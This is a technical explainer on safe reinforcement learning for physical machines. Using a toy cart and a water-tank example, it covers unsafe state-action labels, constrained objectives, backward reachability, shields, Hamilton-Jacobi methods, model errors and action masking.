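# Safe reinforcement learning with labelled unsafe state-action pairs in robots and industrial plants

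## What it means to label an action as unsafe in a given state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. It receives a numerical reward for the result of each action and gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some errors are unacceptable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected long-term reward in problems where it also matters to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints, during learning, later use, or both. Safety is harder to ensure during learning because the controller cannot yet predict which actions will damage the machine. One remedy is to label certain actions as unsafe in certain states and prevent the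 controller from executing them.

### A cart and a wall

For example, suppose a cart on a straight track should drive towards a wall at the end and stop one metre short of it. At every time step, the controller reads the *state*, which consists of the distance to the wall in metres and the speed in metres per step. It then picks an *action*: accelerate (speed goes up by one), coast (speed stays the same) or brake (speed goes down by one, or stays at zero). The cart moves forward by its new speed, and if the distance drops to zero or below, it has hit the wall.

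The controller receives a *reward* after each step, a number that scores the step. Suppose the cart loses one point per step, to discourage delay, and gains ten when it comes to rest at the mark. The controller should maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive five steps later count as 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between reward and return with a drone that is low on battery. Hovering over the users it serves brings more reward immediately, but flying off to recharge brings more in total.

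The controller's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, often by assigning a probability to each action. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

This set-up is formally called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the history adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. Speed therefore has to be part of the state, because what happens next to a cart three metres from the wall depends on whether it is standing still or moving at two metres per step. Usually the controller does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn about them by acting.

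### Trial and error on a machine that can break

Learning what an action is worth takes *exploration*, which means trying actions whose worth is still uncertain. A common method, called ε-greedy, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and there are three actions, the controller has at least a one-in-thirty chance of accelerating on every visit to every state, whether it is three metres from the wall or thirty. That chance remains even after the controller has learned that accelerating at three metres ends in a crash. Ten thousand visits to that state would lead to more than 300 crashes.

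In a simulator, 300 failures require only 300 resets and a little electricity, but on a real track they could wreck 300 carts or require repeated repairs to one. García and Fernández write that most exploration methods ignore the risk of actions, and they warn of damage or injury to the learner and its surroundings. Bista likewise notes that drones cannot freely crash thousands of times in the real world.

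Many exploration algorithms come with proofs that they will eventually learn to act well. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), these proofs tend to assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other state. Under that assumption, an algorithm can simply favour the states it has rarely visited. Most physical systems violate the assumption because they would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. A wrecked cart, for example, cannot drive back to the start, but an algorithm that favours rarely visited states may steer the cart towards a wreck.

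*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents which explore enough to become optimal in the long run will, in sufficiently difficult environments, end up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem concerns very general agents in such environments, so it does not predict what will happen to a cart on a track, but it gives reason to doubt that better algorithms alone will make exploration safe. The paper compares this with childhood, where "breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not," and parents arrange for most mistakes to be survivable.

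Engineers often do as much of the learning as they can in a simulator. But *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the transfer from simulation to real systems as a research area in itself, and lists things a model can get wrong, such as an unknown payload, sensor noise and the plans of other agents. Some learning still happens on the real machine, and someone has to decide in advance what the controller must not try there.

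### The label belongs to a pair

The unsafe label applies to a *state-action pair*, which is one action considered in one state, because the same action can be good in one state and bad in another. Bista lists this dependence on state among the things that set reinforcement learning apart from other machine learning. For the cart, accelerating is harmless twenty metres out but unsafe three metres out at speed two. Banning acceleration everywhere would be simpler, but the cart would never arrive. Declaring a region of the track off limits would also be simpler, but it could rule out states from which the cart can still brake safely, such as the one at three metres.

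*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Neither opening the gripper nor holding a glass in mid-air is dangerous in itself, but opening the gripper while the glass is in mid-air breaks the glass.

A precise version of the label comes from Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, a paper about retraining a controller for a new task without losing its safe behaviour on the old one. They start from a set of unsafe states Sᵤ, the states in which the damage is happening. For the cart, that is contact with the wall. The label is then

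U(s, a) = 1 if P(s′ ∈ Sᵤ | s, a) > 0, and U(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

A state-action pair is unsafe if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. The *allowed actions* in a state are those with U(s, a) = 0. A state is safety-critical if at least one action in it is labelled unsafe. In all other states, the controller may take any action.

| Distance, speed | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
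|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m, speed 2 | allowed (17 m, speed 3) | allowed (18 m, speed 2) | allowed (19 m, speed 1) |
| 5 m, speed 2 | allowed (2 m, speed 3) | allowed (3 m, speed 2) | allowed (4 m, speed 1) |
| 3 m, speed 2 | unsafe (hits the wall) | allowed (1 m, speed 2) | allowed (2 m, speed 1) |
| 2 m, speed 3 | unsafe (hits the wall) | unsafe (hits the wall) | unsafe (hits the wall) |

In the bottom row, no safe action is left. Anisimov and colleagues have to assume that such states do not occur, because their method guarantees nothing unless every safety-critical state offers at least one safe action. Yet the cart can reach the bottom row by accelerating when it is at five metres, which is allowed under the one-step label. This is a *delayed danger*, and catching it takes a model that predicts more than one step ahead.

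Because the definition covers "any chance at all" of a crash, a pair can be labelled unsafe even if it rarely leads to one. Suppose the motor surges in one acceleration out of a hundred and adds two to the speed instead of one. A cart standing two metres from the wall could normally accelerate once, brake, and stop exactly at the mark. With the surge it hits the wall one time in a hundred, so the pair is labelled unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It restricts the cart little here, since the cart can still roll up to the mark at speed one, but such caution can be more limiting elsewhere. García and Fernández report that Gaskett, in 2003, used a grid with a cliff and random disturbances to test a learning rule that judges every action by its worst outcome, and found the rule extremely pessimistic.

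The forbidden pairs in U must be supplied to a controller that does not know the transition probabilities, and Anisimov and colleagues say engineers can often specify them without knowing the dynamics either. This is easier because the definition depends only on whether a probability is zero, not on how large it is. In Frozen Lake, one of their test environments, a player crosses a small grid of ice with holes in it, and the whole labelling function is the rule that a player next to a hole must not move towards it. This is convincing on a grid, but for a real cart, with a load that varies and brakes that wear, the rule would need to include a number that somebody would have to measure.

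### Penalties and cost limits

Most of the literature uses milder methods than exclusion. The simplest is to subtract points for a crash. Suppose that a hard approach saves the cart with the surging motor three steps, worth three points, but hits the wall one time in a hundred. With a penalty of 100 points, crashes lower the hard approach's average score by only one point, so the learner will prefer it. The penalty has to exceed roughly 300 points before the learner prefers the cautious approach (ignoring discounting and the forfeited ten points, which barely matter here). Whoever picks the penalty therefore decides how much reward justifies a given risk of crashing, perhaps without meaning to.

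A policy with a high average return can still do very badly in its worst case. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Heger of two policies with average returns of 311 and 310 points, leaving out a small term common to both. In the worst case, the first policy returns 44 points and the second still returns 310. An agent that maximises expected return would choose the first policy despite its much lower worst case.

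*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes further ways a penalty can fail. A hand-written reward may leave out a detail that the learner then exploits. Even a correctly written reward may produce a policy that fails in states absent from training. The learner may also become safe by giving up on the task, which for the cart would mean staying parked.

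The other common alternative keeps the costs in a separate account. In a *constrained Markov decision process* each step has a reward and also a cost, and the learner maximises the expected return subject to a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

This removes the need to choose a reward penalty for a crash. It still constrains an average, though, and discounting can allow a policy that is certain to crash to satisfy the limit. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the limit d is 0.01. A cart that is certain to hit the wall after fifty steps has an expected cost of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is within the limit.

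The limit makes more sense without discounting. If the average number of violations per run is at most 0.01, then at most one run in a hundred can contain any. The converse fails, because a policy that breaks the rule in only one run out of 200, but ten times in that run, averages 0.05 violations per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a suitable cost function can make an expected-cost limit imply a bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe set, but that the two requirements are not equivalent. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) observes that methods built on the average often struggle to enforce the probability bound in practice. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that setting the limit to zero may ruin performance on the task.

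On a real machine, a learner with no prior knowledge discovers the penalty or cost attached to an unsafe action by incurring it. Krasowski and colleagues write that such methods let the agent explore all actions and states regardless of safety, and that they can be unsafe during training, especially at the start. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that are safe after convergence from methods that are safe during training, which require every intermediate policy to respect the constraints as well. Excluding labelled actions is meant to provide safety during training. Either the controller never selects a labelled action, or a component between the controller and the machine blocks it, so no crash has to happen before the action is ruled out.

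### Three grades of assurance

Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three types: soft, probabilistic and hard. They write each constraint as a function c that must not exceed zero. For a cart that must stay at least a metre from a wall, c could be one minus the cart's distance from the wall in metres, which is zero or less as long as the cart is far enough away.

*Soft* assurance only encourages c ≤ 0. Brunke and colleagues put both the penalty and the expected-cost limit in this lowest grade. Krasowski and colleagues point out its great advantage, which is that it needs no explicit model of the machine or its surroundings because the learner learns about safety from experience. This reliance on experience is also a limitation. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) restrict the policy's choices with a learned estimate of future cost and prove an upper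 bound on the expected cost that holds throughout training. The bound depends on how accurate the estimate is, so safety during training depends on what the learner has already found out.

*Probabilistic* assurance requires c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. Brunke and colleagues apply this probability to each time step, whereas *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies it to the entire run. If the steps were independent, 99 per cent per step over a hundred steps would leave about a 37 per cent chance of a run without violations. To get this grade, an engineer needs a probabilistic model or enough data to build one, and some methods also need a cautious set of safe states to start from. Some dangerous actions will still occur. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the approach for cases where nobody can put firm bounds on the disturbances. In those cases the one-step label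 can become useless. If a model has Gaussian noise on the cart's position, every action has some tiny chance of causing a crash, so U would be 1 everywhere.

*Hard* assurance means c ≤ 0 at every step, and it requires the most knowledge. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. The model can be much cruder than the system, as long as it errs towards including too many possible outcomes. They use it to derive a *safety function*, which returns 1 for a state-action pair verified as safe and 0 otherwise (the opposite convention to U). This function may reject some harmless actions but must never accept a dangerous one. They say provably safe learning is not applicable without such a model. Even with one, engineers often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable harm caused by others does not count as a violation, for example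 when someone else's cart rolls into one that has already stopped.

How strictly a machine must avoid unsafe actions depends on how much harm a single violation can do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases such as collisions in autonomous driving and voltage limits in power systems. It finds soft constraints adequate in simulation, or where the system can recover, as from a slight overshoot in speed. It recommends training with soft constraints and then adding a hard filter to the finished controller. That is sensible if the training happens in a simulator, but training on the real machine requires the filter, and the labels it relies on, from the first step.

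The one-step rule allows the cart to accelerate five metres from the wall, even though this makes a crash certain on the following step, so it remains unclear which pairs should be labelled unsafe. Labels also limit what the learner can find out. A cart that may not accelerate near the wall collects no data on what would have happened there, so it can never discover from its own experience that an engineer drew the line too cautiously.

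## Working out delayed dangers from a model

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), delayed dangers like the cart's at five metres are the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) give the example of a tightrope walker who loses balance. The walker has not fallen yet, but no movement can now prevent the fall.

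A learner would discover such delayed dangers late, and do a lot of damage in the process, because the damage occurs some steps after the action that caused it. An engineer with a model of the machine can instead calculate these dangers by working backwards from the damage.

### The backward algorithm

The calculation needs a finite list of states and actions and, for each state-action pair, a list of the states that can follow. It then takes four steps:

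1. Label every pair that can cause damage at the next step.
2. Call a state unrecoverable if all its actions carry a label.
3. Label every pair that can lead to an unrecoverable state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

As with the one-step label, a single possible bad outcome is enough, because the controller cannot choose what follows its action. It can choose the action, though, so a state becomes unrecoverable only when its last action carries a label. (Research on gas turbines calls such states "supercritical".)

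To try this on the cart, let d be its distance from the wall and v its speed, which now cannot exceed 3. Suppose a thin buffer also covers the wall, so reaching d = 0 does no damage yet and the cart crashes only when d < 0. This gives the algorithm one more step to find.

At (5, 2), meaning d = 5 and v = 2, accelerating leads to (2, 3). Braking there leads to (0, 2), where the cart has not yet crashed. But from (0, 2), the cart crashes even if it brakes, because its speed is still one. The algorithm finds this chain by working backwards from the crash. In the table, the first pass is step 1, and each later pass is one round of steps 2 and 3.

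| Pass | New labels | One of them | States that now have no allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | braking at (0, 2), which crashes | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) |
| 2 | 9 | braking at (2, 3), which leads to (0, 2) | (2, 3) |
| 3 | 3 | accelerating at (5, 2), which leads to (2, 3) | no new ones |
| 4 | 0 | | |

The same action is safe one metre further back. Accelerating at (6, 2) leads to (3, 3), and braking three times then takes the cart through (1, 2) and (0, 1) to a stop at (0, 0).

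The cart is simple enough that a formula can confirm the result. A cart that brakes from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 metres before it stops, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. A state is therefore recoverable only if d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, which is one metre at speed two and three metres at speed three. An action that brings the speed to v′ moves the cart v′ metres before it can start braking, so the action is safe only if d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2. Accelerating to speed three was therefore unsafe, because it requires six metres and the cart had five.

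### Why the algorithm ends and what it leaves

The algorithm never removes a label, and every pass except the last labels at least one new pair, so it must stop on a finite model. On a 20-metre track with distances in whole metres, the cart has 84 states and 252 pairs, so the algorithm needs at most 253 passes. It takes four and ends with 30 labelled pairs, 12 of which would not appear in a list of immediate dangers.

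The 222 pairs without a label form a *closed safe set*. Roderick and colleagues call a set of pairs closed if every state that its pairs can lead to has at least one action in the set. They call a closed set safe if none of its pairs is immediately dangerous. The unlabelled pairs are safe in this sense because step 1 removed all immediate dangers. They are closed because step 3 would have labelled any pair that could still lead to a state without an allowed action, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

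A controller that starts in a state with an allowed action, and only executes allowed actions, will therefore always have another one available. Krasowski and colleagues prove this by induction: each verified action leads to a safe state that again has a verified action. The guarantee does not cover a controller switched on at (2, 3), where every action is labelled unsafe because the danger can no longer be avoided.

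The labels are also no stricter than the given model requires. Step 1 labels no pair in any closed safe set, because none of those pairs is immediately dangerous. Each state in the set therefore keeps an allowed action after the first pass, so the second pass cannot label any of the set's pairs either, and the same holds for every later pass. The algorithm thus leaves the largest closed safe set.

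A set can be closed and safe without being useful. A cart at (0, 0), for example, can stand there forever without breaking a rule. Roderick and colleagues use the term "safe islands" for regions that a learner can enter but not safely leave, and they exclude them by requiring a safe way back to the starting region. The cart has no reverse gear and there is a wall at the end of its track, so that requirement would forbid the whole trip.

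### Shields from written rules

A real plant has far more states than a cart, but an engineer can often run the backward calculation on a much cruder model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this for a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to one litre flows out, and between one and two litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

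They write these requirements in *temporal logic*, a notation for rules about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". One of the rules is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Standard software turns such rules into an automaton, a finite set of states that tracks what the rules currently require, for example how many more steps the valve must stay closed. This memory has to be part of the system's state, because whether the controller may close the valve depends on when it last opened it as well as on the water level.

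Another automaton describes how the water level can change. Combining the two gives a two-player game with 602 states. In each round, the environment chooses the next water level from those the model permits, and the controller responds with a valve setting. The environment wins if a rule is ever broken. The controller's *winning region* is the set of states from which it can prevent this forever, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. The same backward algorithm finds this region, with the environment's moves replacing the possible outcomes.

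The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute forbids opening the valve above a level of 93. An open valve stays open for three seconds and can let in six litres while nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 could bring the tank to its limit of 100. At the low end, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because the tank could lose three litres during the three seconds the valve would stay closed. An engineer could have found these two numbers by hand, but computing a shield becomes worthwhile when a dozen rules interact.

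Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation, whatever the learner did afterwards. The amount of computation depends only on the rules and the crude model. For example, the game leaves out how much energy the heater uses at each water level, which the learner has to find out.

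### Continuous motion

Drones and cars do not come with a list of states, since position and speed vary continuously. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which takes its name from the differential equation behind it, replaces the yes-or-no label with a safety margin. Let l(x) be the distance of state x from failure, with zero or less meaning that the failure has happened. The value of a state is then

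V(x) = inf over disturbances d, sup over controls u, of the smallest l along the path.

In words, V is the closest the system comes to failure if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. A state with V ≤ 0 is unrecoverable. For the cart, which has no disturbance, the best control is to brake, so V = d − v(v − 1)/2. At (2, 3) this gives −1, meaning that the brakes would bring the cart to rest one metre too late. (With its buffer, the cart can also live with V = 0.)

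In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), Bansal, Chen and colleagues explain the method with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The calculation starts from all states in which they are already too close and works backwards to find those from which the other aircraft could force a violation despite the best evasive manoeuvre. It plans for the worst possible pilot, without assuming that the real pilot is hostile, because a margin that holds against the worst pilot holds against all others. It also gives the other aircraft a small advantage by letting it react at once to each control input, though it cannot foresee later ones. The solution includes the best evasive action in every state, which can serve as a fallback controller.

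Computing V can take a long time because a standard solver stores it on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit on standard hardware at six state variables, and its five-variable example needs about 159 million grid points. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a similar limit of five or six and adds that even small problems take seconds to minutes, so engineers mostly run these solvers offline.

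Six state variables can already be too many for computing V on a grid. For a vehicle with six, *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a computation of more than 115 hours on a powerful machine, even on a deliberately coarsened grid. The resulting controller crashed before finishing three laps because the values between the grid points were too imprecise. The theory guarantees safety for the exact V, but this guarantee does not extend to a coarse table of its values.

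Bansal and colleagues review methods that avoid one large grid by splitting a system into smaller ones that share some variables. Researchers have used these methods to compute exact sets for a drone model with ten state variables, but only because its equations happened to split in a suitable way. Other methods train a neural network to satisfy the differential equation at sampled points. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, warn that plain training of this kind does not necessarily give an accurate V and that the result depends heavily on which points are sampled. According to *HJ-Gauss* (2026), the best-known network method, DeepReach, reportedly works with nine variables but loses accuracy beyond that.

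Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, compared a learned unsafe set with a grid solution on a slice of a pursuit problem that was small enough for both methods. The area common to both sets was 92 to 95 per cent of the total area they covered. That is close, but if the grid solution is right, the remaining five to eight per cent consists of false alarms and missed hazards, and this figure does not separate the two.

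A machine that moves continuously but also switches between modes, like a gearbox, is a *hybrid system*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that determining the exact reachable sets of such systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case, even with unlimited memory, and that the algorithm it proposes may never finish. The argument that labels must run out applies only to finite models.

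### Sets, invariants and proofs

A *set-based* method checks one proposed action by working forwards from the current state, rather than backwards from every possible failure. It uses a simple shape, such as a box, a polytope or an ellipsoid, to enclose all the states that could follow, and moves this shape through the model step by step. In the test that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the controller applies the proposed action once and then a planned sequence of actions, such as braking to a stop. The action passes if every state in the predicted sets is safe and the last set lies inside a region already known to be safe.

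Suppose the cart's wheels can slip, so that each step that moves it covers up to 0.25 metres more or less than intended. The cart is seven metres from the wall at speed two, and the proposed action is to accelerate. After that step it is between 3.75 and 4.25 metres from the wall, after braking once between 1.5 and 2.5, and after braking twice between 0.25 and 1.75. It then stops, so the action passes. From six metres, the cart could stop anywhere between 0.75 metres short of the wall and 0.75 metres beyond it, so the test rejects the action, even though the cart would sometimes stop in time. The shape may also contain states that can never occur, because a box rarely fits the possible states exactly, and this adds false alarms but no missed hazards.

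The "region already known to be safe" is usually a *control invariant set*, a set of states where some action is always certain to keep the system inside the set. For the cart without slipping wheels, it consists of all states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. It is the same idea as the closed safe set, but it contains states instead of state-action pairs. An engineer can compute it once in advance, as Krasowski and colleagues do for their benchmarks. During operation, the safety function only has to check that every state that can follow the proposed action is in the set.

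Fulton and Platzer used *theorem proving*, which avoids both grids and shapes. The engineer writes a formula for the safe actions and proves, with the help of software, that it holds for every state at once. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) lists theorem proving among the common ways to verify actions, and cites work by Hunt and others with differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

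A cart that moves continuously shows what such a formula looks like. Suppose it accelerates at A, brakes at b, and its controller decides anew every T seconds. If it accelerates from speed v, it covers vT + AT²/2 before the next decision and is then moving at v + AT. From that speed it needs (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the rule that the cart may accelerate only if

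d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

With v = 4 metres per second, A = 1, b = 2 and T = 0.5, the cart needs about 7.2 metres. This one formula covers infinitely many states, and it still works if somebody changes the top speed or the length of the track. But a person has to find the formula, which is much harder for a walking robot than for a cart.

### Looking only some steps ahead

A controller that only simulates a few steps before it acts can miss a delayed danger. For the cart at (5, 2), two steps are not enough. It accelerates to (2, 3) and brakes to (0, 2) without crashing, so a two-step test accepts the action, but the cart crashes in the third step. A cart with a top speed of ten would need a look-ahead of about ten steps, and someone has to know that number beforehand. A short look-ahead is sound only if it has to end in a safe region, as in the set-based test. That test would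 have rejected the action because the cart is still moving at (0, 2).

Jin and colleagues use a shield for safety and an N-step look-ahead for performance. Their controller uses Dyna-Q, a method that learns from real steps and also trains on steps simulated with its own model of the environment. The shield relies on an externally supplied fallback controller and a supplied set of states in which that controller is known to work. It allows an action only if every state that can follow is in this set. If the current policy would leave the safe region within N steps, the controller simulates the situation in its model with the shield on, then takes the action that performed best.

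Tests of this method used small grid worlds where obstacles had appeared on the learner's known route. Without a shield, the learner ran into them. With a simple shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop, it stood still in front of them forever. Looking one step ahead let it find a way round, taking on average about 6 per cent more steps than the shortest route. Looking two steps ahead reduced the extra steps to under 5 per cent, but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. In another world, a closed gate opened after three steps, and the simple shield did best because the learner only had to wait. In all these tests, the fallback controller provided all the safety, and the look-ahead added none.

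Sometimes nobody can supply a full model or a fallback controller that works everywhere. For such cases, Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) propose SHERPA in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*. The algorithm needs only intervals that contain the machine's dynamics and a limited ability to sense that a fatal state is near. It relies on temporary safety functions, called backups, which it finds as it explores. For a cart, the interval for braking might be 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second squared, and a cautious controller would plan with 1.5. SHERPA kept a simplified quadrotor out of dangerous states. Aircraft altitude control needed an extended version, OptiSHERPA, because the dynamics were too complex for the original. Both tests were simulations, where researchers can choose intervals that contain the true dynamics.

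### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the model covers what the real machine can do. Krasowski and colleagues also assume that the dynamics do not change over time and that the controller can measure the state with bounded error. An engineer cannot tell from the calculation when one of these assumptions is false.

Suppose the valve of the water tank fails and lets in three litres per second instead of two. The shield permits opening at 93, and three seconds later the tank has overflowed. When the environment does something that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues move the game to a "paradise state", in which the controller counts as the winner whatever happens next. This is logically sound but does not prevent the overflow. As they point out, such an event proves the model wrong, so a plant could at least use it to trigger an alarm.

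Wear develops more slowly. Suppose the brakes of the continuously moving cart have weakened from 2 to 1.6 metres per second squared, but the formula still uses the old value. When the cart is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, the formula permits accelerating because it requires only 7.2 metres. Half a second later, the cart has 5.9 metres left and needs 6.3 to stop. With the correct value, the formula would have required about 8.5 metres at the start.

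One answer is to keep checking the model during operation. Bansal and colleagues review a safety framework that compares its predictions with what the machine does. It takes over when the calculated safety margin runs out or when new observations undermine confidence in that margin. A real quadrotor learned under this framework without crashing, although the safety calculation treated it as a simple point mass. It also backed away from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced. This is encouraging, but the monitor needs some evidence of a fault before it can react, so it helps more with gradual faults, such as brakes that fade over weeks, than with sudden ones, such as a cable that snaps.

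Even a perfect model gives wrong labels if the controller looks up the wrong state. If the sensor of the step-by-step cart reads six metres when the true distance is five, the controller looks up (6, 2), finds that accelerating is safe, and crashes. Late readings cause the same error. At speed two, if a reading of six metres is one step old, the cart is now four metres from the wall. An engineer can correct a known delay by calculating the state forward with the actions already sent, but must allow a safety margin for random error.

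Paudel and Borquez measured how errors in a drone's estimated position affect a safety filter. They simulated the drone flying past a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre, in the worst possible wind. The error in its estimated position had a standard deviation of about 15 centimetres. Without a filter, the drone hit the obstacle in every run. With a filter that used a correctly computed Hamilton-Jacobi margin but treated the estimated position as exact, it still collided in 70.8 per cent of 2,000 runs. The filter intervened too late, on average only 28 centimetres from the obstacle's edge.

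They then included the uncertainty of the estimate in the state and treated surprising measurements as another move of the opponent. The filter then intervened 91 centimetres from the edge, and none of 2,000 runs ended in a collision. The unsafe set was on average 3.65 times as large at the first intervention, yet the total correction to the drone's controls fell slightly, because early corrections can be gentler. A plain filter with a large fixed margin also prevented all collisions, but intervened even earlier. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this result, because it gives a probability of about 98.9 per cent that the drone is clear of the obstacle at any one moment, and Paudel and Borquez do not extend it to a whole flight.

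In another of their simulations, a vehicle evades a pursuer with deliberately large sensor noise. The filter was much more restrictive there. The unsafe area grew on average by a factor of between 14 and 37, depending on the uncertainty, and the filter intervened in at least 91 per cent of the runs, compared with about a fifth for the plain filter. The collision rate fell from between 24 and 30 per cent to 2.5 per cent or less. Many of the added labels must be false alarms, where the vehicle would not have collided, but the controller cannot distinguish these from real dangers when it has to act.

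Other people and machines cause the same problem, since a model can seldom predict them and has to allow for everything they might do. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step. Their grids have 36 or 49 cells, so a planner would have to treat more than half the grid as occupied to provide hard guarantees.

A model that allows for too many failures can rule out all useful actions. Suppose the engineer models the step-by-step cart's brakes as able to fail in any step. The backward algorithm ignores how likely an outcome is, so it must allow for the brakes failing every time. After about twenty passes, it has labelled as unsafe every action of a moving cart, as well as accelerating from a standstill. Only parked carts remain in the closed safe set. If the engineer instead assumes that the brakes fail at most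 once on each approach, the cart may accelerate from speed two to speed three at nine metres, compared with six for perfect brakes. The cart can then do its job, but the guarantee doesn't cover a second failure on the same approach.

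## Keeping labelled actions from being executed

Labelling an action unsafe protects a machine only if something stops the learner from executing it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. *Action masking* lets the policy choose only from allowed actions. *Action replacement* substitutes an allowed action if the policy chooses an unsafe one. *Action projection* changes an unsafe choice to the nearest allowed action.

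The three methods need different information from the safety function. Masking needs the whole set of allowed actions in the current state. Replacement needs only to check whether the chosen action is allowed and to have one safe alternative. Projection needs the boundary of the allowed set, so that it can find the allowed action nearest to the chosen one.

### Masking a finite list of actions

Suppose the step-by-step cart is five metres from the wall at speed two, and its policy accelerates with probability 0.5, coasts with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.2. Accelerating carries an unsafe label there, because the cart could no longer stop in time. Masking sets the probability of accelerating to zero and divides the other two by their sum, which is 0.5. The cart now coasts with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4. In general, with φ as the safety function,

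π′(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), where the sum runs over all allowed actions b.

In practice, the programmer makes this change one step earlier. A neural network usually gives each action a score, which can be any number, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 have exponentials of about 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which give the cart's original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to replace the score of an excluded action with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. The exponential of that number is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. If the first action is excluded, the other two exponentials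 add up to 2.5, so the softmax returns 0.6 and 0.4 without any rescaling.

The mask also affects learning. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the scores so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. Suppose the cart coasts and the return is one point. With a softmax policy, the update raises the chosen action's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other action's score in proportion to that other action's probability. With the mask, the score for coasting therefore changes by +0.4, braking by −0.4 and accelerating by 0. Without the mask, the changes would be +0.7, −0.2 and −0.5.

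Huang and Ontañón justify the masked update by treating the mask as part of the policy, even though it comes from outside the policy that the method is trying to improve. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies, and the update follows the true gradient of the masked policy. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) cites this work as showing that masking preserves convergence, but their proposition shows only that each update points in the right direction on average, not that learning will arrive at a good policy.

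A programmer can lose even this property by using the mask to choose actions but computing the update from the unmasked probabilities. The cart would still never accelerate at five metres. But the score for accelerating there would fall whenever coasting or braking earned points, and the cart could never raise it by accelerating and earning points. Huang and Ontañón call this "naive" masking, and in their tests on a strategy game, agents trained this way usually learned more slowly than agents trained with the correct version.

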